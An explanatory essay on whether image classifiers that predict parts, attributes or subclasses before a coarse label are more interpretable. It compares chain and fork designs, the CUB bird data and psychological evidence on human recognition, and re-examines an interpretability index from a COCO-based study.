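# Image classifiers that recognise parts or sub-concepts before the label: are they more interpretable, and how is that tested?

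## What these classifiers do, and what "more interpretable" can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "bird". Most classifiers return only the label. Some researchers build classifiers that first predict finer contents of the picture, such as a wing, a striped coat, a dog or the species of a bird. These finer predictions are called sub-concepts, and the broader final category is called the coarse label. The designers argue that a person can see from the sub-concepts why the classifier returned its label. Whether this is true depends on how the classifier computes the label and how one defines "interpretable".

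### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers. A small picture, 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 numbers. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), explains how these numbers are processed by a convolutional network, the dominant design from about 2012 to 2020. The network slides a filter, a block of 5 × 5 × 3 weights, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 numbers beneath them and adds the products. The sums form a 28 × 28 grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Six filters produce six maps. Another layer of filters then runs over those maps, and so on, until a last layer turns the final features into one score per label. The network chooses the label with the highest score.

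The network learns its filters through training, which adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels people gave to a large set of example pictures. Since 2021, transformers have largely replaced convolutional networks. They cut the picture into patches and relate the patches to one another, but they also turn learned features into label scores.

In a sense, every such network may already recognise parts before wholes. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described layers that combine edges into small motifs, motifs into parts of familiar objects, and parts into objects. But nothing inside the network is labelled. Filters in the first layer are easy to inspect and mostly detect edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones are much harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to read networks from their internals, reports that individual neurons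 often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, illustrate this with a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, so a high value in that unit is not enough to tell which of the three is in the picture.

Researchers can look for a concept such as wing colour in an already trained network by training a small extra predictor (a probe) to predict it from the network's features. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, call such interpretations "suggestive but fraught". Even when a probe predicts wing colour very well, it is hard to check whether wing colour affects the label. This is one reason to choose the sub-concepts in advance and train a named output for each.

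### Four relations between fine and coarse

In descriptions of these classifiers, "fine to coarse" can refer to four different relations. The first is between a part and a whole, as a wing is part of a bird, or whiskers and a tail are parts of a cat, the example in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025). The second is between an attribute and the thing that has it, as a zebra is striped. The third is between objects and the scene they appear in. *Multi-Semantic Image Recognition Model and Evaluating Index* (Zhao, Wang and Liu, 2021) proposes a model that is meant to infer from a person and a dog in a scene that the whole picture belongs under "animal". The fourth is between a subclass and a superclass, as a flamingo is a kind of bird.

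These support different inferences. If the picture shows a flamingo, it must show a bird, so there is no evidence to weigh. But "it is a bird because it is a flamingo" explains little, because it skips the hard visual work of recognising the flamingo.

A wing is not conclusive evidence of a bird, because bats and aeroplanes have wings too. The classifier has to weigh the wing together with a beak or feathers. But a wing occupies a definite region of the picture, so an experimenter can cover that region and see how the classifier's output changes.

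Attributes are also evidence for the label, and some are more useful than others. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, says that stripes and fur are more useful than "quadruped" for identifying an animal's species, and that a model may be unable to identify reptiles if its attributes don't include "scales". An attribute can describe a single part, like a blue belly, or have no specific region, like overall size.

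Scene categories depend on convention. A photograph of someone walking a dog goes under "animal" only because whoever drew up the categories decided so, and it could just as well go under "person" or "street". The example also involves a subclass relation, since a dog is an animal. A test result for one of these relations may not hold for the others.

### Chain and fork

Write x for the image, c for the list of sub-concept values and y for the label. Designers can connect the three in two basic ways:

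```
chain:   image x  →  sub-concepts c  →  label y
fork:    sub-concepts c  ←  image x  →  label y
```

In a chain, a concept encoder g computes the sub-concepts c from the image x, and a label predictor f computes the label y from c alone, so y = f(g(x)). The concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues is a chain whose middle layer has an output for each human-named concept. In a fork, the network first computes image features h(x), then computes c and y separately from those features, without using c to compute y.

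In an invented example, a chain and a fork both classify a photograph of a robin on a branch. Both display the scores "wing 0.9, beak 0.9, fur 0.1" and the label "bird". The chain computes its label by adding the wing and beak scores and subtracting fur, and outputs "bird" if the total exceeds 1 and "mammal" otherwise. Here the total is 1.7. The fork computes its label from the image features using other weights, and may have relied on the branch and the sky. If a user changes the wing and beak scores to 0, the chain's total falls to −0.1 and its label changes to "mammal". The fork's label stays "bird" because it isn't computed from those scores. Koh and colleagues likewise point out that editing the concept scores c doesn't change the label y in what they call multi-task models, which are forks.

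The advantage of forks is accuracy. In the same authors' comparison on bird photographs, the fork named the wrong species 16.2% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary classifier and 19.9% for the best chain. Anyone choosing by label accuracy alone would take the fork and lose the ability to edit.

Some designs in between add a side channel, which gives the label predictor further information from the image alongside the sub-concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* explains that this is done because the chosen concepts limit a chain's accuracy. Editing c in such a model can change the label, but a user can no longer change one concept cleanly, since the side channel may also carry information about it.

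In a chain, the arrow from c to y guarantees only that the label depends on the numbers in the middle layer. The label predictor may still give "beak" a weight of zero, so that the beak value has no effect on the label. The number shown for "beak" may also have little to do with beaks.

### The bird photographs

Much of the evidence comes from one collection, CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr, with about 60 for most species (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, marked the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph. They also answered 28 questions about each bird, such as its belly colour and beak shape, which yield 312 yes-or-no attributes. The species are sorted by order, family and genus. CUB therefore offers parts, attributes and subclasses, but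 no scene categories. Identifying the species is hard because many sparrow species look nearly alike even to expert birdwatchers. The 2011 baseline classified 10.3% of uncropped photographs correctly.

The attribute labels are inconsistent because a single worker, usually not a bird expert, judged each photograph, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this inconsistency by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which reduced the number from 312 to 112. Most later work on concept bottlenecks uses this version.

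Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels produced by the vote with the original judgements of individual photographs and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. The two can differ because the bird's pose hides its legs, because males and females differ in plumage, or because the worker made a mistake. An attribute therefore counts as "correct" in the processed data if it is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it.

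Caltech also warns that CUB photographs overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which many vision networks are first trained, including those Koh and colleagues used for this task. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of its test pictures, which is a reason to trust comparisons between similarly trained networks more than any single accuracy figure.

### Four claims inside one phrase

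Espinosa Zarlenga points out that the field has no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability. As proxies, researchers measure how accurate the labels and concepts are, and whether the labels improve when someone supplies the true concepts. It is more useful to split "more interpretable" into four claims, any of which can fail while another holds.

| Claim | Tests that address it | A result that would count against it |
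|---|---|---|
| The sub-concepts are correct | Comparison with annotations; joint scoring, which accepts a prediction only if sub-concepts and label are both right | Wrong sub-concepts beside right labels |
| The label depends on them | Editing sub-concepts and recomputing the label | The label stays the same whatever one edits |
| Each one means what its name says | Measuring hidden information in the scores; masking image regions; substituting meaningless concepts | The "beak" score stays high with the beak covered |
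| People understand or predict the model better | Studies with people | Users do no better than with the label alone |

Correctness is the easiest to measure and the most often reported. Koh and colleagues define task accuracy as how well f(g(x)) matches the true label, and concept accuracy as how well g(x) matches the true concepts, averaged over the concepts. This average can be misleadingly high. They report that CUB attributes are absent about nine times as often as they are present, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would score around 90%. Saralajew and colleagues observe that, with species-level attribute labels, a model could also recognise the species, look up its attributes and reach 100% concept accuracy without inspecting any of them in the picture. Joint scoring would not reveal that this model infers the attributes from the label, and a fork can pass joint scoring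 as easily as a chain.

Testing whether the label depends on a predicted sub-concept requires an intervention, which means replacing the sub-concept's predicted value with another and recomputing the label. Espinosa Zarlenga values interventions because they distinguish a model that uses its concepts to predict the label from one that only outputs them alongside it.

But a label can depend on a score with a misleading name. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a component that can predict a concept may also encode other information. Saralajew and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the encoder predicts "curved beak" from cues to the species elsewhere on the bird. The label predictor then learns to treat the beak score as evidence of species. If a user looks at the beak and corrects the score,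 the corrected value means something different from what the predictor learned, so the new label no longer reflects the user's judgement about the beak.

An older distinction underlies the four claims. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language software, but their terms apply equally well to image classifiers. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst case. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out testing faithfulness against correct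 answers provided by people. Concept accuracy is measured against such answers, so it bears on plausibility. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from tests of dependence and of meaning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They call for measuring faithfulness by degree, because they doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes assessing faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and every proxy brings its own assumptions. A chain with a simple label predictor is easier to assess than most models, since anyone can inspect the weights between c and y. However, the step from x to c is usually a deep network as hard to read as any other.

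Studies with people can test whether explanations improve decisions, which is a separate question from whether they reveal how a system works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Better decisions are still useful, but explanations don't always produce them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants, one on fraudulent emails and one on two sparrow species from CUB. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw the model's label, the label with its concepts, or the label with concepts they could edit.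 Concept bottleneck models improved accuracy over label-only support only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people actually used the editing. These findings are about help with a task, and a study has to measure separately whether people can predict the model's answer on a new picture.

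## The argument from human recognition

Designers often defend these classifiers by comparing them with people. Zhao and colleagues describe identifying the contents of a picture first, and judging its category from them, as "more in line with the human thinking mode". ROCK, a network that finds parts before it chooses a category, comes with a similar defence: Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, cite a psychological theory of object recognition and the early ability of infants to recognise parts. The designers of ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a picture with patches of training pictures, appeal to the way experts explain their classifications. Spelled out, the argument runs:

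1. People recognise a thing by first recognising its parts.
2. A network that predicts parts first and the label second therefore reasons as people do.
3. People can understand reasoning that resembles their own.
4. So people can understand how such a network reached its label.

Psychologists have been testing the claim about people for half a century, with mixed results. Even if the results were clear, they might not apply to networks.

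### Recognition by components

ROCK is based on the theory in *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987), which proposes that people recognise objects from an arrangement of simple volumes called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. In this theory, the visual system first extracts edges, producing something like a line drawing. It then divides the drawing at deep concavities, such as where a cup's handle meets its body, and identifies each piece as a geon. Finally, it matches the geons and their arrangement against memory.

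The visual system identifies a geon from properties of edges that rarely change with viewpoint. A straight edge looks straight from almost anywhere, and parallel edges usually look parallel. Biederman treated each geon as the volume a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis. The cross-section has straight or curved edges (two options) and one of three degrees of symmetry. It stays the same size, expands, or expands and then contracts (three options), and the axis is straight or curved (two options). Together, these options give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons.

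The arrangement matters too, since an arc makes a cup when it is on the side of a cylinder and a pail when it is on top. Biederman counted 57.6 ways of relating two geons by relative size, position and type of join. The number is fractional because he estimated that "above" and "below" apply to only 80% of objects. With 36 geons, this allows about 74,600 objects with two geons (36 × 36 × 57.6) and 154 million with three. He estimated, generously, that a person knows 30,000 kinds of object, so two or three geons should usually be enough to identify one.

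Biederman and his collaborators tested this prediction on 48 people with line drawings of 36 common objects. Each drawing appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a jumble of lines to stop further processing. Some drawings lacked most of their components, such as an aeroplane that needs nine to look complete but was drawn with only the fuselage and two wings. When complex objects had only three or four components, people still named almost 90% of the objects correctly.

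Another experiment removed lines from drawings of 35 objects. In the "recoverable" drawings, viewers could mentally continue the lines across the gaps. In the "nonrecoverable" drawings, the gaps fell at the concavities and the remaining lines joined up misleadingly, so that a cup's handle seemed to run into its rim. The median error rate for the nonrecoverable drawings was 100%. Even with five seconds to look, people who had named the intact pictures beforehand failed on more than 60% of these drawings. People got 65% of the recoverable drawings wrong at 100 milliseconds but were highly accurate at longer exposures. Missing corners alone don't explain the difference, because when the experimenters removed corners from other drawings without creating false continuations, errors fell below 10% at 750 milliseconds.

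These results are good evidence that recognising an object depends on recovering how it divides into pieces, but weaker evidence for the kind of parts that classifiers predict. Biederman acknowledges that no experiment tested his particular set of geons, or even whether the set has a limit. Geons are also shapes, without names like "wing". In his theory, a person can recognise an aeroplane from an arrangement of shapes without first classifying any of them as a wing, and may identify the wing only afterwards. He gives a similar example, in which people see a cylinder drawn on its own as solid but see it as hollow when it forms the body of a cup. This suggests that recognising the cup changes how they interpret its part.

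The theory largely does not cover how people tell bird species apart. It addresses how people first categorise an isolated object, usually as a "chair" or a "bird", and gives colour a secondary role. When Biederman estimated how many kinds of object people can readily identify, he left out "wood thrush" because it is too hard to tell from "sparrow". Classifying the CUB photographs requires such distinctions, and many of CUB's attributes are colours.

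Studies of young children also suggest that parts matter. Rakison and Butterworth (1998) recorded the order in which toddlers touched toy animals and vehicles, and found that 14- and 18-month-olds grouped the toys by legs and wheels more than by kind. Tversky and Hemenway (1984) report from earlier research that children find part–whole relations easier than the inclusion of one class in another. They add that young children overlook small parts, even ones important to how a thing works. These findings concern which features children use or notice, not the order in which they see them, so a toddler who sorts by legs could still see the whole animal first.

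### Wholes, scenes and faces

Navon (1977), in *Forest Before Trees*, argued that people take in the overall structure of a scene before its details. He used large letters made of small ones, such as an H built from small S's. In one task, people heard the name of a letter and had to respond to it while looking at such a figure. A conflicting large letter interfered with their responses, but conflicting small letters did not. In another task, they had to identify either the large letter or the small ones. The large letter interfered with identifying the small ones, but the small ones had no effect on identifying the large one.

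According to Kimchi (2015), this effect, called global precedence, is unlikely when the figure spans more than about 7 to 10 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length. It is also weaker when people know where the figure will appear. And the small letters aren't parts of the large one in the way that a wing is part of a bird. A large H made of small S's would still be an H if dots replaced the S's, but not if the crossbar were removed. So Navon's experiments are evidence against the idea that people always start with the finest detail, but they don't show whether people recognise the large H from its three strokes.

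Speed is another difficulty for the idea that parts come first. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond if they saw an animal. Participants were right 94% of the time, and their brain activity for pictures with and without animals began to differ after about 150 milliseconds. That is too fast for anyone to list a tail, four legs and fur and then conclude "animal", but not for a visual system that detects many parts at once, and Biederman's theory assumes that matching happens in parallel.

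Faces are the clearest case of a whole affecting the recognition of its parts. Tanaka and Farah (1993) taught people the names of several faces and then asked, for instance, which of two noses belonged to a particular person. People answered more accurately when they saw the noses in a complete face than when they saw them alone. This advantage disappeared with upside-down faces, scrambled faces and houses. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people process the whole face earlier than the nose. Biederman thought faces might be a special case and warned against generalising from them. But a designer who appeals to human vision in general needs to give a reason for leaving faces out.

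### Starting in the middle

People seem to recognise an object as a chair before they recognise it as furniture or as a living-room chair. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this middle level of category basic. In their experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a colour photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. The group of 15 that heard basic names, such as "chair", took 535 milliseconds on average to confirm a correct match. The group that heard broader names, such as "furniture", took 591 milliseconds, and the group that heard narrower names, such as "living-room chair", took 659.

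Rosch and colleagues suggested that people first recognise a chair, then infer that it is furniture and look for more details to decide what kind of chair it is. If so, people move from fine to coarse to reach "furniture" and from coarse to fine to reach "living-room chair". The researchers present this as speculation, since response times can't show that people used one judgement to reach another. The students tested might have recognised furniture directly, only more slowly.

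The order also varies with the task and the person. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) found that people could detect an animal in a briefly flashed photograph about 50 milliseconds faster than they could detect a bird or a dog. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts categorise things in their own field as quickly at the narrower level as at the basic one. Rosch and colleagues first listed "sparrow" and "eagle" as basic categories within "bird", but their students could rarely identify plants and animals more narrowly than "tree" or "fish". Such students probably recognise "bird" first, whereas an experienced birdwatcher may recognise the species just as fast. A network designed to imitate human recognition of birds would have to imitate either the students or the birdwatcher.

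Tversky and Hemenway proposed that parts make the basic level special. They reanalysed lists of attributes that Rosch's students had written, in 90 seconds per list, for names at all three levels. Parts made up 20% of the attributes for broad categories such as furniture, 64% for basic categories and 60% for narrower ones. Basic categories such as chairs and lamps differ mainly in their parts. Narrower categories such as kitchen chairs and living-room chairs have the same parts and differ in other ways, while the members of a broad category such as "vehicle" mostly share a function.

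This matters for choosing a classifier's sub-concepts. Parts should help explain why something is a bird and not a fish, but two species of sparrow both have wings and beaks, so explaining the species requires attributes such as colour. The study provides little evidence about the order in which people see things, because the students described what they knew about a named object without seeing a picture.

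### Fine to coarse, or coarse to fine?

The evidence is mixed, and designers draw opposite conclusions about what a human-like network would do. Zhao and colleagues say that their network should go from fine to coarse, recognising a person and a dog before it concludes "animal". Yang, Wen and Mian (2022) say in *Multi-Grained Interpretable Network for Image Recognition* that people compare features "from coarse to fine". Their network classifies a bird as a seabird, then as a gull, and finally as a Western Gull. Both groups cite their design's resemblance to human thinking as a reason to call it interpretable.

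Neither paper offers much evidence for the resemblance to human recognition. Zhao and colleagues cite no study of human vision. Yang and colleagues cite two works, but neither is about recognising objects in pictures. One is on how people make choices and change strategy over different timescales, and the other is on AI systems that reason over databases of linked facts.

Both claims could be true, because they concern different relations. People may work from objects to the category of a scene, and from a broad class of bird to a species. But then there is no single human order for a network to copy, and each designer needs evidence about the relation that the network uses. Yang and colleagues would also need evidence that people use the same groups of species. They formed their groups by clustering features that a network had learned, and people who classify birds from coarse to fine might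 group them differently.

In *Where to Focus*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence on birds. They tracked the eyes of people classifying CUB photographs at four taxonomic levels: 13 orders, 37 families, 122 genera and 200 species. Participants played a game, described in the *Supplementary Materials*, in which they had six seconds to learn the difference between two birds from different categories, then six seconds to decide which of the two categories a new photograph belonged to. The eye-tracker recorded where they looked during this decision. Each of the ten participants saw a different tenth of the photographs and played a separate round for each level.

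Liu and colleagues report that people tended to look over the whole bird when identifying its order or family, and concentrated on smaller regions when identifying its genus or species. They take this as support for a network that attends to more local detail at finer levels, and give the example of a viewer classifying a summer tanager first by order, then by family and finally by species. But the participants never made those judgements in sequence. They answered a different question in each round, so where they looked may simply reflect what each question required, such as overall shape to tell a duck from a sparrow, or a stripe to tell two sparrows apart.

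The design has other weaknesses. Only one person played with each tenth of the photographs, so that person's way of looking at a given bird cannot be separated from how people in general look at it. Each participant also saw the same photographs again in later rounds, so familiarity could have changed where they looked. Liu and colleagues support their conclusion with sample gaze maps but no statistical comparison between levels. Six seconds is also more than ten times as long as Rosch's students needed to confirm that a picture showed a chair, so the eye movements probably reveal more about deliberate comparison than about the first moment of recognition.

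### Seeing something and saying why

Even if psychologists agreed that people recognise parts first, it wouldn't follow that people can understand a network that works the same way, because people have little insight into how their own vision works. Someone can recognise a chair in half a second without being able to describe the steps. Introspection wasn't enough to study those steps, so Biederman removed lines from drawings and Navon built letters out of other letters.

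Designers who speak of human reasoning may instead mean the reasons people give for a judgement after making it. A birdwatcher asked how she knows a bird is a robin will point to its red breast. That is a good reason, but she may have recognised the robin from its posture or overall look before she thought about the breast.

Rosch and colleagues gave three-year-olds sets of three pictures and asked which two showed the same kind of thing. When the matching pair were, say, two cats, the children chose correctly 99% of the time. When the experimenters asked why the pictures belonged together, the children named the category only 65% of the time. They could evidently see that two animals were of the same kind without being able to name the kind.

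Adults can usually give a reason, but it isn't always the right one. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Choosing stockings is very different from recognising birds, but the experiment shows that a person can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

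A justification can be useful even when it doesn't describe how the judgement came about. Anybody can check that a bird has a red breast, which is evidence that it is a robin. This helps to establish whether the label is right, but not what produced it. If a network's explanation resembles the reasons a birdwatcher would give, it is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not necessarily faithful.

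In the invented robin example, the chain and the fork have identical displays, so a birdwatcher would find them equally natural, although only the chain computes its label from the parts. Showing the parts a moment before the label would make the fork look even more human without changing how it computes the label.

A network can also be easy to check without recognising things the way a person does. It might multiply each of CUB's 112 attribute scores by a weight and add up the results. Probably nobody recognises a crow that way, but a user can read the weights, change a score and see whether the label changes. Whether the stated parts caused the label depends on the network's computation, so one has to examine the network to find out, rather than rely on facts about human vision or how people justify themselves.

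### A shared vocabulary

Defenders of these classifiers have a good reply if they appeal to shared vocabulary instead of comparing the network with human vision. Few people could use the information that unit 217 of a network has a value of 0.9, but if the unit is named "yellow belly", they can look at the picture, see that the belly is white, and correct the score. In a chain, the network then recomputes the label from the corrected score. This doesn't require people to recognise birds by their bellies, or the network to do anything resembling human thought.

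Tversky and Hemenway's work gives some reason to expect part names to serve well here. People largely agree on what an object's parts are, and a part's name often conveys both how it looks and what it does. A handle, for example, is long and thin and is there to be grasped. Part names won't be enough to distinguish closely related species, but people also have words for colours and patterns.

The reply assumes that the network's "yellow belly" score tracks yellow bellies. If it tracks the species instead, like the "curved beak" score that Saralajew and colleagues describe, a user who corrects it might never suspect the problem, because the familiar name gives her no reason to ask what the score measures. With unit 217, she would at least be aware that she didn't know what it measured.

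## Deriving a coarse category from fine labels

Some of these classifiers name the objects in a picture, or the exact kind of object it shows, rather than predicting parts or attributes. They then derive a broader category from those names. Zhao and colleagues argue for this design more plainly than most, and they propose measuring its interpretability with an index that counts how often the classifier gets both the contents and the category right.

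### Photographs that fit only one category

Zhao and colleagues started from COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined and named the objects. COCO sorts 80 kinds of object, such as dog, bus and spoon, into 12 groups. It has no category for a picture as a whole, and many pictures would fit several groups. A picture of a dog on a sofa, for example, could go under animals or furniture. They therefore kept only the pictures whose objects all belong to one group, and used that group as the coarse label.

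The researchers made an exception for people, who can appear in any kind of picture. "Person" stayed among the 80 fine labels but no longer belonged to a group. This left 11 coarse labels, including "animal", "transport", "dining tools" and "food". The filter kept 60,554 of COCO's 123,287 pictures, and they used 58,107 of these for training and 2,447 for testing.

The filter makes the step from objects to category trivial. Any picture with a dog in it is an "animal" picture, because the filter removed pictures of dogs on sofas. In the researchers' example of a person and a dog, the person doesn't affect the answer. A list of 79 objects and their categories would be enough to classify every picture correctly if someone supplied the true objects. A trained network might still give "person" some weight, perhaps because people are common in sports pictures, but the task doesn't require it to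 weigh evidence.

### Two classifiers and one sum

The network begins with a feature extractor, for which the researchers tried three standard convolutional networks: VGG16, ResNet34 and DenseNet121. An object classifier with 80 outputs and a category classifier with 11 outputs follow it. Training reduces the sum of two penalties, or losses, one for each classifier:

```
L_all = L_fine + L_coarse
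```

Zhao and colleagues don't make clear whether this design is a chain. They write that the category classifier judges a picture by the objects already recognised, which describes a chain. But they give no formula for that classifier's input, and they describe training both classifiers "after the feature extractor", which would fit a fork equally well. Either design can be trained by adding the two losses, so the summed loss doesn't show which one they used. If the category classifier does read the object classifier's output, it could receive either the final list of objects or all 80 scores.

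The researchers tried two ways of turning the 80 scores into a list of objects. One converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, then takes as many of the highest as there are objects in the correct answer. For this version they used focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the score of a correct object. If γ is 2, this multiplies the penalty by 0.01 for an object that scores 0.9 and by 0.25 for one that scores 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on correct objects with low scores.

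The other version scores each object separately between 0 and 1 and lists those above 0.7. It uses ordinary cross-entropy loss, which penalises low scores for objects that are present and high scores for objects that are absent.

### The index

Each test picture has one of four outcomes, abbreviated with F for fine and C for coarse, each followed by a letter for true or false.

| | Category right | Category wrong |
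|---|---|---|
| All objects right | FTCT | FTCF |
| Any object wrong | FFCT | FFCF |

Zhao and colleagues count only FTCT as an interpretable prediction. They define four scores from the number of pictures with each outcome:

```
IA = FTCT / (FTCT + FTCF + FFCT + FFCF)
IR = FTCT / (FTCT + FFCT)
IP = FTCT / (FTCT + FTCF)
IF = (α² + 1) · IP · IR / (IP + IR)
```

Interpretability accuracy (IA) is the share of all pictures for which the classifier gets the category and every object right. Interpretability recall (IR) is the share with every object right among pictures whose category is right. Interpretability precision (IP) is the share with the category right among pictures whose objects are all right. IF combines IP and IR, and is their harmonic mean because the researchers set α to 1.

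The paper does not report how often its two-level network got the category right, but dividing IA by IR gives this coarse accuracy. FTCT cancels, leaving (FTCT + FFCT) divided by the number of pictures. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of the same feature extractor trained on coarse labels only.

| Network and version | IA | IP | IR | Coarse accuracy (IA/IR) | Trained without fine labels |
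|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, focal loss | 0.6502 | 0.9947 | 0.7544 | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| ResNet34, focal loss | 0.6841 | 0.9981 | 0.7774 | 0.880 | 0.866 |
| DenseNet121, focal loss | 0.7295 | 0.9988 | 0.8102 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| VGG16, threshold 0.7 | 0.4947 | 1.0000 | 0.6146 | 0.805 | 0.846 |
| ResNet34, threshold 0.7 | 0.5856 | 1.0000 | 0.6799 | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| DenseNet121, threshold 0.7 | 0.5488 | 1.0000 | 0.6632 | 0.828 | 0.895 |

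With focal loss, adding fine labels raises DenseNet121's coarse accuracy from 0.8946 to about 0.900. That is about 14 more test pictures classified correctly, which could easily be chance. The other two networks gain about 1.5 percentage points, so a small real benefit is plausible, but the researchers report only one figure for each network and no repeated runs. With the threshold, coarse accuracy falls for all three networks, and DenseNet121 gets about 164 more pictures wrong than it did without fine labels.

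The recovered figures are approximate. Zhao and colleagues report an IF of 0.8913 for DenseNet121 with focal loss, but applying their formula to their reported IP and IR gives 0.8947. They may have averaged the scores over batches of images, in which case IA/IR would differ slightly from the true coarse accuracy.

### From the score to interpretability

The best IA, 0.7295, comes from the version that receives the number of objects in advance. For a picture of a person and a dog, it outputs exactly two names, so it can't add a third by mistake. For a new photograph, someone would have to count the objects first. The threshold version has to determine the number itself, and its IA is only 0.5488. Part of this drop may come from the loss function, which also differs between the two versions.

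IA also depends on how many objects each picture contains, because any error makes the whole list wrong, whether the network misses a person beside a dog or labels the dog a spoon. If a network recognised each object 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get everything right in 90% of pictures with one object but only 59% of pictures with five.

The researchers regard it as a sign of the network's "black-box nature" when it gets a picture's category right but its objects wrong. But a chain that derives the category from the objects would make such errors too. If it finds the dog, overlooks the person and concludes "animal", its reasoning is still easy to follow. If it mistakes the dog for a cat and concludes "animal", the displayed "cat" is wrong but is still the reason for the label. That explanation is faithful, but IR counts it as a failure because IR measures only whether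 the sub-concepts are correct.

A high IP seems closer to evidence that the network's category depends on the objects it recognises, but the network may still be getting the category from something else. Zhao and colleagues conclude from a high IP that once the network has recognised the objects, the category is almost determined. In their dataset, the filter makes this true for anyone who knows the objects.

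Even so, the IP figures suggest that object errors and category errors are related. DenseNet121 with focal loss named all the objects correctly in about 1,787 test pictures, and it got the category wrong in about 10% of pictures overall. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 178 of the 1,787 would have the wrong category, but only about two do. A chain would produce this pattern, but a fork might too, because a clear photograph of a dog is easy for both classifiers, and the image features that identify a dog are also good evidence of an animal.

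A chain and a fork can get identical scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose both classify 100 photographs, 90 of which show either animals in fields or tableware on kitchen tables. The chain predicts the object labels and looks up their category. The fork predicts the same object labels, but its category classifier uses only the background and outputs "animal" for grass and "dining tools" for a tabletop.

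In 73 photographs, both networks get the object and the category right. In 17, they mistake the object for another in the same category, such as a sheep for a cow, but still get the category right. The remaining ten show dogs sitting in kitchens. The object classifier, trained on few or no images of dogs indoors, labels them as bowls, so the chain predicts "dining tools". The fork predicts the same category based on the tabletop.

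| Both networks | Category right | Category wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All objects right | 73 | 0 |
| Any object wrong | 17 | 10 |

The chain and the fork both have an IA of 0.73, an IP of 1 and an IR of 73/90, or 0.81, close to the real figures for DenseNet121. The list of objects explains the chain's answers but has no effect on the fork's. No score computed from these four counts can distinguish the two, but changing "sheep" to "bowl" in the list and recomputing the category would distinguish them.

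### Adding up subclasses

When the fine labels are subclasses, designers can avoid this ambiguity by computing the coarse label from the fine ones with one of two common rules. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, take the most probable subclass and look up its superclass. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, add up the probabilities of the subclasses in each superclass and choose the superclass with the largest sum.

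The two rules can disagree. Suppose a network gives a blurred picture these probabilities:

| Superclass | Subclass probabilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | truck 0.40, car 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Animal | cat 0.20, dog 0.18, deer 0.17 | 0.55 |

The most probable subclass is "truck", so the lookup rule answers "vehicle". The summing rule answers "animal", which is the better answer if the probabilities are accurate, since it will be right 55% of the time. The best rule can depend on the scoring metric, and *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) uses these sums to derive different rules for different metrics.

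Under the lookup rule, the explanation is simply that the picture shows a vehicle because it shows a truck. Under the summing rule, the explanation is that the picture probably shows a cat, a dog or a deer, although the network can't determine which. That may accurately describe a blurred picture, but many displays show only the top label at each level, which here would be "truck" and "animal". A user would probably conclude that the network had contradicted itself, even though it computed "animal" entirely from the subclass probabilities.

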